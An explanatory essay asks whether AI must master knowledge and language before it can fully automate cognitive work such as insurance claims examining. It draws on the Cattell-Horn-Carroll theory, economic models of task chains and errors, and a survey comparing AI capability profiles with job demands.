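# Must AI master knowledge and language before it can fully automate cognitive work?

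## What is being asked, and which abilities are meant

Cognitive work is work people do mainly by thinking, reading, writing and talking. A typical example is the job of an insurance claims examiner, who decides whether an insurer has to pay a claim and how much. The examiner reads the claim form, the policy, and the medical bills or police report, checks them against the company's rules and the law, and writes to the claimant or the doctor when something seems inconsistent. The examiner then pays the claim, refuses it, or sends the file to an investigator. The job involves some arithmetic, mostly with sums of money, and hardly any coding.

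Official descriptions of the job agree. O\*NET OnLine's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, lists fifteen skills, with reading comprehension first and writing sixth. Programming is not on the list. Mathematics appears under "knowledge", along with English, office procedure and law. About 93% of the workers surveyed write letters or memos every day. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* adds that people who handle property claims must know what construction costs, and people who handle health claims must know which treatments are medically necessary. Newcomers start on small claims under an experienced colleague and move to bigger ones as they learn.

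AI's most publicised successes have been in coding and mathematics, and it isn't obvious how much we can infer from them about work in a claims office. Does AI need a certain level of acquired knowledge and language skill before it can do a job like this without help? If so, have current models reached that level?

There are three main answers. The first is that AI needs both and still falls short, because models know a great deal but not reliably enough, or not the right things. The second is that AI needs both, but models mastered them some time ago, so any remaining obstacles to automation lie elsewhere, such as in memory or vision. The third is that AI doesn't need to master either first, because a system that reasons well and learns fast can look up the policy wording and the price of a new roof, as a bright new hire would.

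Some of this disagreement is about facts. A fair amount of it comes from people meaning different things by "automate" and "know".

### What counts as full automation

Full automation of cognitive work means that AI does every non-physical task of a job to the standard the job requires, with no human needed to complete or correct the work. For a claims adjuster, this includes reading an inspection report and noticing that it doesn't match the photographs, but not physically inspecting the damaged house.

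The word "every" sets a high bar because a job contains many tasks. *The Turing Trap* (2022) gives the example of radiology, where an AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist and still leave twenty-six other tasks on the radiologist's O\*NET list, such as comforting a worried patient or agreeing a care plan with other doctors. AI has improved a lot since 2022, so the example is a safer guide to how many tasks a job contains than to which ones AI cannot do. Similarly, the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that software can estimate an insurance payout from photographs of a damaged car, but that is only one part of claims work.

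Raising a worker's output is also different from fully automating the job. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) separates automation, which replaces human labour with machine capabilities, from augmentation, which expands what people can do. A claims office that gets through twice as many files with the same staff has augmented them. Even if it laid off half of them, the job would not be fully automated as long as the other half had to handle the unusual cases.

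Surveys of AI researchers have set a stricter test. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) counts an occupation as fully automatable once machines could do the work better and at a lower cost than people, with no human help. Full automation of labour arrives when that holds for every occupation. This test adds cost and includes physical jobs such as surgery and truck driving. An earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked separately about machines beating people at every *task* and at every *occupation*. On average, respondents expected an even chance for occupations only after 122 years, much later than for tasks. The gap is odd if an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Perhaps the researchers saw something in a job beyond its separate tasks, or perhaps they didn't compare the two definitions. The dates deserve little weight anyway, because the forecast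 for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

People often equate "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) with automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) defines AGI as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at human levels "and thus automate them". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it by its cognitive abilities instead of its economic effects, as AI that has at least as wide a range of mental skills as a well-educated adult and is at least as good at them. They measure it with ten abilities worth 10% each, and add that the score is not a direct predictor of automation. That seems right, since a well-educated adult who was new to a claims office could not do the examiner's job the next day.

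So AGI in their sense may not be enough for full automation. It is harder to say whether it is necessary. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI on freelance projects, argues that an AI able to automate all current remote work would probably have many of people's general cognitive skills. This conjecture is plausible, but it concerns all remote work at once, and a system with strange gaps in its abilities might still manage one particular job.

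### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychology has a standard form of the distinction between knowing things and working things out. It began in the late 1930s, when the psychologist Donald Hebb tested epilepsy patients in Montreal after surgeons had removed parts of their brains, and got puzzling results. One man's measured IQ rose from 83 to 94 after he lost both frontal lobes. Another patient, after an operation on the right temporal lobe, scored well above average on language tests and below average on most tests that didn't involve language.

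Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, uses the letters to reconstruct what came next. Hebb concluded that adult intelligence has two components. Intelligence A is direct intellectual power, which peaks in adolescence and then slowly declines. Intelligence B is the product of that power, "a store of solutions, so to speak, for common problems". Hebb presented the idea at a psychology conference in September 1941, where Raymond Cattell also spoke. Later that month Cattell sent Hebb a draft that divided adult ability into "fluid" and "crystallized". Hebb replied the next day, "It duplicates my own, in other wording". After some tense correspondence, Cattell credited Hebb in his 1943 paper with having independently stated "two thirds of the present theory". In later life Cattell maintained that the two had reached the idea separately. Brown thinks the core idea was Hebb's, and that is hard to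 dispute. But Hebb granted that Cattell had added something by connecting fluid ability to the general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation across many tests.

In Cattell's version, fluid ability is the ability to perceive relations between things, new or old. Crystallised ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field that people formed using fluid ability but can now apply without it. For example, an examiner who spots a padded repair bill at a glance had to puzzle over such bills at first. Cattell compared these habits to dead coral, whose outline shows where the living organism used to be.

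**Crystallised knowledge**, or acquired knowledge, means facts, concepts and know-how gained through learning and experience and available for use. **Fluid reasoning** means solving new problems that cannot be solved by recalling earlier learning.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Psychologists have since split these two abilities into many. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) combines the work of Cattell and John Horn with John Carroll's 1993 survey of the field. All three relied on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The usual picture has the general factor at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and narrow skills such as vocabulary at the bottom. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* counts seventeen broad abilities.

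The theory does not treat "knowledge" as one thing. As Rusche and Ziegler (2023), in *Measuring Domain-Specific Knowledge*, explain, it puts four broad abilities under the heading of acquired knowledge. With fluid reasoning added for contrast, and using the narrow skills that *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists, they look roughly like this in claims work:

| Broad ability | What it covers | A claims examiner's use of it |
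|---|---|---|
| Crystallised intelligence | General information, vocabulary, listening, speaking | Following what a claimant says on the phone |
| Domain-specific knowledge | Specialised knowledge that society doesn't expect of everyone | Repair costs, common policy exclusions |
| Reading and writing | Decoding words, comprehension, composition | Reading the file, writing the refusal letter |
| Quantitative knowledge | Mathematical facts and procedures | Applying a deductible |
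| Fluid reasoning | Induction, step-by-step deduction, reasoning with quantities | Seeing that a new kind of story cannot be true |

**Language ability** means skill in understanding and producing connected text, from decoding words to reading long documents and writing for a purpose. It closely matches the reading-and-writing row but also includes vocabulary, from the crystallised intelligence row.

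Mathematics appears twice in the table, because knowing a formula is acquired knowledge and reasoning with unfamiliar quantities is fluid reasoning. "Good at mathematics" could describe either, in a person or in a model. The row for domain-specific knowledge matters more here, because it holds most of what distinguishes an examiner from other literate adults. Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten abilities on CHC, but they deliberately leave out specialised know-how. The only knowledge they test is general knowledge that most well-educated people have met, so an AI could get full marks without knowing anything about roofs.

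The best-known criticism of CHC theory is that the evidence for it is circular. Test publishers used the theory to design the Woodcock-Johnson intelligence tests, and researchers then used results from those tests to confirm it. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, largely accepts this criticism for the early years but calls it moot today, citing an analysis of six test batteries and more than 3,900 people that supported the theory's classification of 65 of 66 tests. This is a decent reply, but McGrew has a stake in the theory, having helped to build it and worked on the Woodcock-Johnson tests. McGrew also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which calls CHC "the most empirically validated model of human cognition".

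McGrew calls the CHC name "an arranged marriage", which the test author Richard Woodcock brokered in 1999 for convenience. Horn thought the general factor was a statistical abstraction, Carroll thought it might well reflect something in the brain, and neither conceded. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes a related dispute that continues today. Some researchers find that scores for the broad abilities add almost nothing once you know a person's overall score, while others find that some of these scores help predict reading, writing and mathematics. McGrew and his colleagues suggest that the general factor may be like an engine's horsepower, a figure that sums up how the parts work together but doesn't cause any of it.

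The more serious limit for the question about jobs is that CHC only classifies tests into families. Reading and writing form their own family, but that doesn't show that any job needs them, or how much.

### How a language model comes to know things

A large language model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training. Developers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next token. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce that error. This process repeats trillions of times during pre-training.

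Suppose the passage says that a home insurance policy does not cover damage from a rising river unless the owner has bought separate flood cover. Grammar narrows down the word after "separate", and knowing how home insurance works narrows it much further, so training pushes the model to learn both. The model picks up facts, vocabulary, style and some reasoning through the same process, and they end up mixed together in its weights. Knowledge stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge. It does not include an insurer's private guidelines if they were never in the training text, and know-how that nobody has written down is an even harder case.

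Later stages of training change how the model behaves. Developers train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. For recent reasoning models, they then use reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times. A program checks the final answers or runs the code against tests, and the training makes successful attempts more likely.

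A pass-or-fail reward of this kind carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was, whereas pre-training corrects the model at every token. This stage is therefore likely to be a slow way to teach a model new facts and a much better way to teach it to use what it already has, by trying an approach, checking it and backing out. The stage also requires some way to grade each attempt. A short program can check whether a sum is right, but not whether a refusal letter is fair and clear. Human graders or other models can judge the letter, but with less certainty.

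### Why labels made for people may not fit machines

Cattell thought that people acquire crystallised ability by using fluid ability to learn. In language models the order looks closer to the reverse, since they first acquire a vast amount of knowledge and get much of their training in deliberate reasoning afterwards. Their abilities may therefore not divide into fluid and crystallised in the same way.

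Hebb saw a version of this problem in 1940. A growing child's abilities mature at about the same rate, so they correlate, and a general level of intelligence is a useful notion. Brain injury can impair some abilities much more than others, and Hebb described a patient who might have a superior adult's vocabulary and a seven-year-old's memory for designs. The correlations behind CHC come from people who mostly grew up in the ordinary way. Models did not develop like this, and their profiles can be more uneven than that of Hebb's patient. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5, a 2025 model, got full marks for reading and writing and zero for storing new long-term memories.

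The tests can also stop measuring what they were meant to measure. A puzzle tests fluid reasoning only if it is new to the solver, and a model may have seen that puzzle or similar ones in training. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to detect this. They also warn that a model can use one strength to compensate for a weakness, as when it searches the web because its recall is unreliable. That spoils the measurement for a psychologist, but an insurer might not care as long as the model handles the claim correctly.

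The labels still describe what a job demands, since a long file has to be read whether a person or a model does the work. But inferring one of a model's abilities from another is risky. An employer can safely assume that a fluent, well-read candidate will remember the interview next week, but would have to check whether an equally fluent, well-read model will remember a conversation.

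## What it means for an ability to be a prerequisite

Testing a model's abilities one by one only helps if we know which of them a job needs, and "needs" can mean several things.

The strongest claim is that an ability is necessary in principle, meaning that no system of any design could do the job without it. In handling insurance claims, this seems true of some information. No system can deduce the price of roof shingles in Tulsa or the exclusions in a particular policy, so it has to get them from somewhere. It is much less clear that the system must store them beforehand rather than read them when the file arrives. Language is harder to avoid, because the policy comes in as text and the decision goes out as a letter.

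A weaker claim is that an ability is necessary for systems built like today's. Language models get facts and much of their reasoning from the same pre-training, so it may be impossible in practice to build one that reasons well but knows little, even if that is possible with a very different design.

The third claim is about price. Suppose a system starts each insurance case knowing nothing about insurance, works everything out from the manuals, gets it right, and costs $400 a case. It can do the job, but an insurer won't use it if human examiners cost less. Here AI needs to know about insurance beforehand only to be cheaper than a person, and it could stop needing to if computing became ten times cheaper.

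If no possible system can do a job without an ability, then today's systems can't do it without that ability either, cheaply or otherwise. The reverse doesn't follow, though people often argue as if it did. Capable models tend to know a great deal, which is decent evidence that current designs need that knowledge but very weak evidence that every possible system would. One working system that lacked the ability would show that it isn't necessary in principle, but it might still be necessary for doing the job cheaply.

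### Thresholds and contributions

For an examiner, reading has a **threshold**, a level of the ability below which nobody can do the job acceptably, whatever their other abilities are. An examiner who can't read the language of the policies can't get through any files. Typing speed also contributes to the work, but typing slowly only reduces the number of files an examiner gets through.

A correlation between an ability and job performance is poor evidence of whether the job requires a minimum level of that ability. If examiners with larger vocabularies settle claims better, vocabulary probably contributes something, but the correlation could look much the same with or without a minimum. A better test would be to find workers who have very little of one ability and plenty of everything else, and see whether any of them succeed. Such people are rare, but AI models with uneven abilities are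 common, so models are better test subjects than people in this respect.

Full automation requires more ability than partial automation because the AI must handle even the hardest required task. Suppose an AI handles 95 of every 100 insurance claims properly and a person handles the other five. Most of the 95 might need only a general idea of how plumbing works, while one of the five depends on whether a pipe burst suddenly or had been corroding for years. The insurer can save a lot of money even if the AI doesn't know about corrosion, but it still needs the person. The average task is therefore a poor guide to what full automation requires.

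The AI has to do only what the job requires. Examiners are supposed to refer suspicious files to an investigator, so an AI that does this at the right moment has done the examiner's job. It can also make some mistakes, since insurers accept a certain rate of them from human examiners.

### How abilities combine

Most tasks use several abilities at once, and whether a weak one is fatal depends on how they combine. The formulas here come, slightly simplified, from a Cambridge study, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They start from the margin *m*, which is a system's capability minus the task's demand for that capability, both on the same scale. A positive margin means ability to spare. For a task that uses three abilities, there are three ways to turn the margins into one overall score *z*:

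- Mean of the margins: *z* = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃) / 3
- Soft minimum: *z* = −(1/τ) × log[(exp(−τ*m*₁) + exp(−τ*m*₂) + exp(−τ*m*₃)) / 3]
- Strict minimum: *z* = the smallest of *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃

The mean is compensatory, since strength in one ability offsets weakness in another. The strict minimum is the weakest-link rule. The soft minimum lies between them, and the "temperature" τ (tau) decides where: as τ shrinks towards zero the result approaches the mean, and as τ grows it approaches the strict minimum. A logistic curve then converts the score into a chance of success, 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). A score of zero means a 50% chance. (The full version adds a constant to *z*, the intercept, which is zero here.)

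A system with margins of +2 in language, +2 in planning and −1 in knowledge has a mean margin of 1, which gives a 73% chance of success. For the soft minimum with τ = 1, exp(−2) is about 0.135 and exp(1) is about 2.718, so the three terms average 0.996. The soft minimum is minus the logarithm of that average, which is almost zero, so the chance is 50%. The strict minimum is −1, which gives a 27% chance.

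The rules differ even more in what they imply about the next improvement:

| Rule | Margins +2, +2, −1 | Both strong abilities raised to +5 | Weak ability raised to +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 50% | 52% | 88% |
| Strict minimum | 27% | 27% | 88% |

If the mean is the right rule, a developer can reach 95% by making an already strong model stronger without ever fixing its knowledge. The same improvement adds only two percentage points under the soft minimum and none under the strict minimum.

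If we swap the labels, so that knowledge has a margin of +2 and planning has −1, every number in the table stays the same. The formulas are the same for every ability, so a weak-link argument for knowledge works equally well for planning, memory or vision. Showing that knowledge is *the* bottleneck requires facts about jobs and models, for instance that jobs demand a lot of it or that models have too little. The margin also shows how an ability can be a prerequisite without being an obstacle, just as a delivery job still requires a driving licence when the applicant already has one.

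Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 for the soft minimum because it let them recover the abilities of simulated systems well, and they leave open whether real tasks follow this rule. The result also depends on how finely you divide up the abilities. With nine margins of +2 and one of −1, the soft minimum gives 72% instead of 50%, because the formula averages before taking the logarithm. The same weakness therefore counts for less on a longer list of abilities, which can't be right, since the job hasn't changed.

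Because the logistic curve is smooth, none of the three rules has a threshold until someone sets a required success rate. If the insurer requires 95% success, *z* must be at least 2.94. Under the strict minimum, every ability then needs a margin of at least 2.94, so each has its own threshold. Under the mean, only the average margin has to reach 2.94, so no single ability has a threshold.

### When every task has to go right

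A job also strings many tasks together. The best-known economic model of this is in Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which takes its name from the seals that malfunctioned on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the failure of one kind destroyed it. In Kremer's model each task has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, the share of the product's full value that survives on average once a worker has done the task. Leaving out capital, expected output is

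*nB* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *n* is the number of tasks and *B* is output per worker when everything goes perfectly.

Because the qualities multiply, four tasks done at 0.99 and one at 0.5 produce 48% of the full value. Perfecting the four good tasks raises that only to 50%. As under the weakest-link rule, the output can't exceed the quality of the worst task, but here a 1% improvement in any task still raises output by 1%.

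Kremer also assumes that quantity can't substitute for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. This assumption is shakier for AI, because an office can run a model ten times on the same file and compare the answers at little cost. That should help with random errors, but not if all ten runs make the same mistake about what the policy covers.

Applying *q* to automation raises a further problem. As Kremer points out, a *q* of 0.95 could describe a worker who always delivers 95% of the value, or one who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. Kremer's firms care only about the average, so they treat these workers alike. An insurer wouldn't, because it can tolerate slightly clumsy letters but probably not wrongly refusing one claim in twenty, so only the first worker might meet its standard without supervision.

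*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a person who divides fixed hours among several tasks, some of which a machine can take over. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Alex Imas's Substack, works through an example in which the quality of each task is proportional to the time the person spends on it. If a machine takes one task out of five, each of the other four gets a quarter more time, and output from those four grows by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. Total output therefore rises as long as the machine does its task at more than 41% of the person's original quality.

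That figure depends heavily on the assumption that quality keeps growing in proportion to time. A refusal letter does not become 25% better because the writer spent 25% longer on it. But the direction of the effect seems right. If AI can do four tasks but lacks a prerequisite for the fifth, the person who does the fifth may become more valuable. This is why Gans and Goldfarb think that counting the tasks in a job that AI can do will overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another.

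The last task is different because automating it leaves no worker to concentrate on anything else. It also changes the firm's incentive. In the Substack essay's example, a firm that spends $10 million to automate one task keeps paying the worker's wage if nineteen other tasks still need a person, and saves the wage only if that task was the last one left. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper, finds a similar pattern for a different reason. Doing one task makes workers better at related ones, so they keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few in a linked group adds little output. Slow change in a workplace is therefore weak evidence that AI is far from meeting the job's requirements.

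Firms may also use AI for a step before it is as good as a person, which is another reason to keep claims about price separate from claims about principle. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of required steps and shows that the cheapest arrangement can give AI a step that people do better, because AI does the steps around it. Presumably, stopping to bring in a person also adds to the cost.

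### How errors add up

Suppose a claim file depends on twenty facts, and a model gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all twenty right with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of its files contain at least one mistake. For 95% of files to be free of errors, the model would have to get each fact right about 99.7% of the time. The same calculation applies to the steps of a task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99% per step, the chance of a faultless run drops below half at 69 steps.

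The 67% figure depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If all the model's mistakes come from one outdated edition of the policy, they fall in the same 2% of files, and the other 98% are clean. If no file contains more than one mistake, only 60% are clean, so 67% is near the low end of the possible range.

Tests of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by taking actions one after another, partly support this. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests them on long series of software requests in which later steps depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time. If success on each segment were independent, it would pass a chain of twenty 35% of the time, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, since the long chains skip some intermediate checks that the single segments include, but the rest is plausibly real competence.

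An agent's ability to recover from errors matters as much as how often it makes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a collection of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes and often never recovered from the first one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that for this reason the chance of an error-free run falls faster with length than a constant failure rate would predict. But Toby Ord, who had first proposed a constant rate, concluded in 2026 that the failure rate goes down as a task proceeds.

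These claims can't both be right about the same thing, but the usual data may not show which is wrong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why. Agents fail early on hard tasks, so the runs still going after several hours are mostly on easier ones. The failure rate then appears to drop over time even if it is constant within each task.

The product of the probabilities is therefore better treated as a baseline than as a forecast. An office can tolerate a fairly high error rate if someone catches the errors before the letter goes out. In most offices today, a person could do that. With full automation, the AI has to catch its own mistakes or have another system do it.

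### Passing on what you can't solve

Office workers have long coped with gaps in their knowledge by asking colleagues. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed why this makes sense when it is difficult to match problems with the people who can solve them. Ordinary workers learn to handle the common or easy problems and pass the rare or hard ones to specialists.

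*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to this model. Every problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, with all difficulties equally likely, and a worker with knowledge *z* solves any problem of difficulty up to *z*. A worker with *z* = 0.8 solves 80% of problems and can pass the rest to a "solver" who knows more. Each request takes a share *h* of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer, so one solver can support 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*)) workers.

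If each request takes half of the solver's available time for one project (*h* = 0.5), a solver can support ten workers with *z* = 0.8, twenty with *z* = 0.9, and a hundred with *z* = 0.98. If AI replaces the workers, the number of people per machine shrinks as AI learns more, but it reaches zero only if *z* = 1 or the firm is willing to leave some problems unsolved.

"Knowledge" (*z*) in this model covers whatever lets someone solve a problem, including reasoning. The model therefore can't show that stored facts in particular are the bottleneck, although the word "knowledge" might suggest that.

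Ide and Talamàs distinguish autonomous AI, which can do work itself as well as give advice, from non-autonomous AI, which can only advise. In their model, firms use autonomous AI at any level of knowledge but leave non-autonomous AI idle if its knowledge is below a certain threshold. An autonomous AI that solves only 40% of problems still produces something when it works alone, or it can work under a person who handles some of the rest, whereas an adviser is useless unless it knows enough to help the person asking.

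Working alone in Ide and Talamàs's sense is much less demanding than full automation, because an unsolved problem in their model wastes only the time spent on it. In a claims office, a customer with a burst pipe still needs a decision, and a wrong decision can be worse than none. Ide and Talamàs also assume that workers who can't solve a problem discover this when they try, and then ask for help. A claims examiner who is confidently wrong doesn't ask, and an AI that guesses would break the hierarchy in the same way.

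In the model, the two kinds of AI also benefit different people. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can hand routine work to machines and handle the exceptions themselves. Autonomous AI that knows only as much as ordinary workers did moves some of them up into solving exceptions, while autonomous AI that knows as much as specialists did moves some specialists down into routine work. AI that only advises benefits the least knowledgeable most, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. Total output is higher with autonomous AI.

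### Three hard cases

If an examiner who remembers almost nothing and looks everything up still makes good decisions, storing those facts is not necessary in principle. Looking things up may also reduce compounding errors. If a file depends on twenty facts, raising the reliability of each from 98% to 99.8% raises the share of error-free files from 67% to 96%. But twenty look-ups at three minutes each take an hour, which may make the examiner too expensive. The examiner also has to know enough to realise that something needs checking. Someone who doesn't know that policies often treat flood water and burst pipes differently won't think to look up the difference. Looking things up therefore plausibly reduces how much knowledge must be stored, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

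A brilliant newcomer who has never worked in insurance couldn't do the job on the first day but might do it very well within a year. The newcomer would still need the knowledge, and would have acquired it by then. In the meantime, the usual apprenticeship on small claims amounts, in Garicano's terms, to having a low *z* and passing many problems on to others. The case does undermine the idea that knowledge has to come *before* the job. A system that retained what it learned from its work could start without the knowledge and acquire it there, though full automation would begin only when nobody had to help it any more.

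Team members can also cover each other's gaps. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) extend their model to two kinds of knowledge, and solving a problem requires enough of both. Suppose the two are law and construction, and claims vary evenly and independently in how much of each they require. The AI scores 0.9 in law and 0.5 in construction, and its human colleague has the reverse scores. Alone, each solves 0.9 × 0.5, or 45% of claims. If the person starts afresh on the claims the AI fails to solve, together they solve 65%. If they can combine their knowledge on a single claim, they solve 81%, because some claims need both the AI's knowledge of law and the person's knowledge of construction.

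People with the right abilities can thus cover each other's gaps only if they can use each other's half-finished work. Ide and Talamàs suspect that current AI is bad at this. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that AI tools tend either to succeed or to fail without leaving useful partial progress.

The prerequisite applies to the team as a whole, not to each member. If the team includes a person, even perfect results would not be full automation. But Ide and Talamàs note that the same mathematics can describe two AI models with different strengths. If one model had legal knowledge, the other had construction knowledge, and they could combine the two, they might together do a whole job that neither could do alone.

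## What jobs demand of the people who do them

Whether knowledge or language limits how far AI can automate a job depends partly on how much of each the job demands. Nearly all the evidence on these demands comes from studies of human work. Some researchers have asked workers and job analysts what a job requires, and others have looked at which workers do it well.

### Reading, writing, mathematics and programming

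O\*NET rates each skill's importance to an occupation from 1 to 5, and its level, meaning how much of the skill the job needs, from 0 to 7. Level is closer to a threshold than importance is, because a skill can be important to a job that needs little of it. For example, a courier who can't read an address can't deliver the parcel, but reading an address is easy.

Reading matters in most occupations, including many outside offices. Singulariki's *Reading Comprehension*, a page on a website that tabulates O\*NET data, shows that reading comprehension has an importance of at least 3 in 729 of 894 occupations, or about 82%. O\*NET also rates "written comprehension", which it classes as an ability rather than a skill, and Singulariki's *Written Comprehension* gives a similar count of 745.

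The ratings behind these counts come from small panels. Eight analysts rated reading comprehension for chief executives, and O\*NET reports an average importance of 4.13 and an average level of 4.63. For facilities managers, the averages are 3.75 and 3.88. Personal care aides have an average importance of 2.88, just under the cut-off of 3. With eight analysts giving whole numbers, that average and its standard error are possible only if seven analysts chose 3 and one chose 2. One analyst's rating therefore keeps care aides out of the group for which reading is "important". The 82% would change a fair amount if the cut-off changed.

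O\*NET's *Essential Skills*, a data file covering 910 occupations, groups writing and mathematics with reading as skills people need for most jobs. Programming belongs to a separate group of technical skills. The grouping fits the claims office, but it doesn't show how well anyone has to write or calculate.

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests adults in literacy and numeracy and asks those with jobs how often they read, write and calculate at work. Workers with higher literacy scores tend to earn more, but this is weak evidence about what their jobs demand. Better readers also stay in school longer and get into better-paid occupations, some of which may pay well for other reasons.

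All of these sources leave out abilities that practically every adult has, and an AI system may lack exactly those. Prunty and colleagues point this out about O\*NET, whose list of skills concentrates on what distinguishes one adult worker from another.

### What 410 employees thought their work needed

Prunty and his colleagues therefore drew up their own list of 18 capabilities, including some that no employer would ask about at an interview, such as object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. They then surveyed employees, some through partner companies and most through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Of the 539 people who responded, the researchers kept 410 after removing those who didn't finish, rushed, or failed a quiz on the capabilities. The typical respondent had a degree and had spent almost six years in the same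 role. The jobs fell into six broad domains, from warehouse work to hospitality and sales.

Each person picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 and ranked them. The top activity got five points, the fifth got one, and the thirteen they didn't pick got zero. Everyone thus gave out 15 points, so an activity of average importance would score 0.83. These are the highest and lowest scores, averaged over the six domains:

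| Activity | Importance |
|---|---|
| Problem solving | 2.04 |
| Decision making | 1.78 |
| Checking | 1.44 |
| Researching | 1.35 |
| Computer use | 0.96 |
| Data manipulation | 0.39 |
| Managing resources | 0.39 |
| Coding | 0.38 |
| Listening | 0.29 |

Researching, which here means finding out about a product, a client or the latest developments, scores more than three times as high as coding. Even in "numerical, data, or programming" jobs, coding scores only 0.68. These scores are a reason not to judge AI's progress mainly by its coding.

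But the bottom row shows that these scores need careful interpretation. The survey's description of "listening" includes taking instructions and reading documents, yet it scored below coding. Respondents were choosing the activities that define their role, and reading documents is part of nearly every role, so the lower score doesn't mean that office workers could more easily do without documents than without code. The coding score has a different problem. Only about twenty respondents rated what coding requires, so 0.38 mixes a few people for whom coding may be indispensable with a large majority who never do it.

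Importance also differs from time spent. Computer use took up 15.7 hours a week and checking 10.2, though respondents thought checking mattered more.

For each of their five activities, the respondents then imagined a "robot helper", chose the five capabilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among them. Across nearly all activities, the most points went to planning, semantic memory (remembering facts), working memory (holding several things in mind at once), language, and procedural memory (remembering how to do learned tasks). The pattern was broadly similar in all six domains, with some differences that fit the work. Warehouse workers, for example, gave more points to spatial reasoning, and people in hospitality and sales gave more to understanding what others think and feel.

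Three of the five leading capabilities are knowledge or language, since semantic and procedural memory are both forms of crystallised knowledge. The other two are planning and working memory. Employees evidently think that knowledge and language matter in most work, but their answers don't show that these are *the* prerequisite.

It is also unclear how well people can report what their minds do at work. Object permanence, spatial reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own thinking) got few points. Prunty and colleagues suspect that people use these abilities without noticing, and the limit of five choices made them easy to leave out. People recruited through companies and people recruited online gave very similar answers, with an average correlation of 0.80 between the two groups' profiles for the same activity, so the results probably don't depend on who answered. But both groups may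 have overlooked the same abilities, which makes low scores in this survey less informative than high ones.

### How six AI systems compared

To compare AI systems with these demands, Prunty and colleagues collected 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much of each capability every question requires, from 0 (none) to 5 (a level that few people reach). The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the models' ratings hardly agreed and merged the remaining sixteen into eight. They then used the soft-minimum formula to estimate each system's capabilities from the questions it got right and wrong.

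On average, the six systems were strongest in semantic memory (5.59), social cognition (4.08) and language (4.02). They were weakest in planning (1.99), in reasoning about how actions and objects bring about results (1.22), and in object permanence (0.29). The scale is logarithmic, so each extra point stands for a capability about 2.7 times as large. Four of the eight capabilities show how the systems differed:

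| System | Semantic memory | Language | Integration and control | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.25 | 5.03 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.12 | 4.96 | 5.06 | 2.37 |
| o4-mini | 6.34 | 2.90 | 2.92 | 1.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.73 | 4.93 | 2.21 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.17 | 2.22 | 4.19 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.95 | 4.07 | 2.91 | 2.31 |

"Integration and control" includes working memory and switching between tasks. Prunty and colleagues conclude that the best systems stand out from the others in planning and control, but differ relatively little in knowledge and language. They suggest that future progress may depend less on adding knowledge than on using it better. If they are right, this supports the view that models already meet the knowledge requirement and that the remaining obstacles are in other abilities.

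The scores mostly support this for knowledge, where five of the six systems score between 5.7 and 6.3. They don't support it for language, where scores run from 2.22 to 5.03, almost exactly as wide a range as for integration and control.

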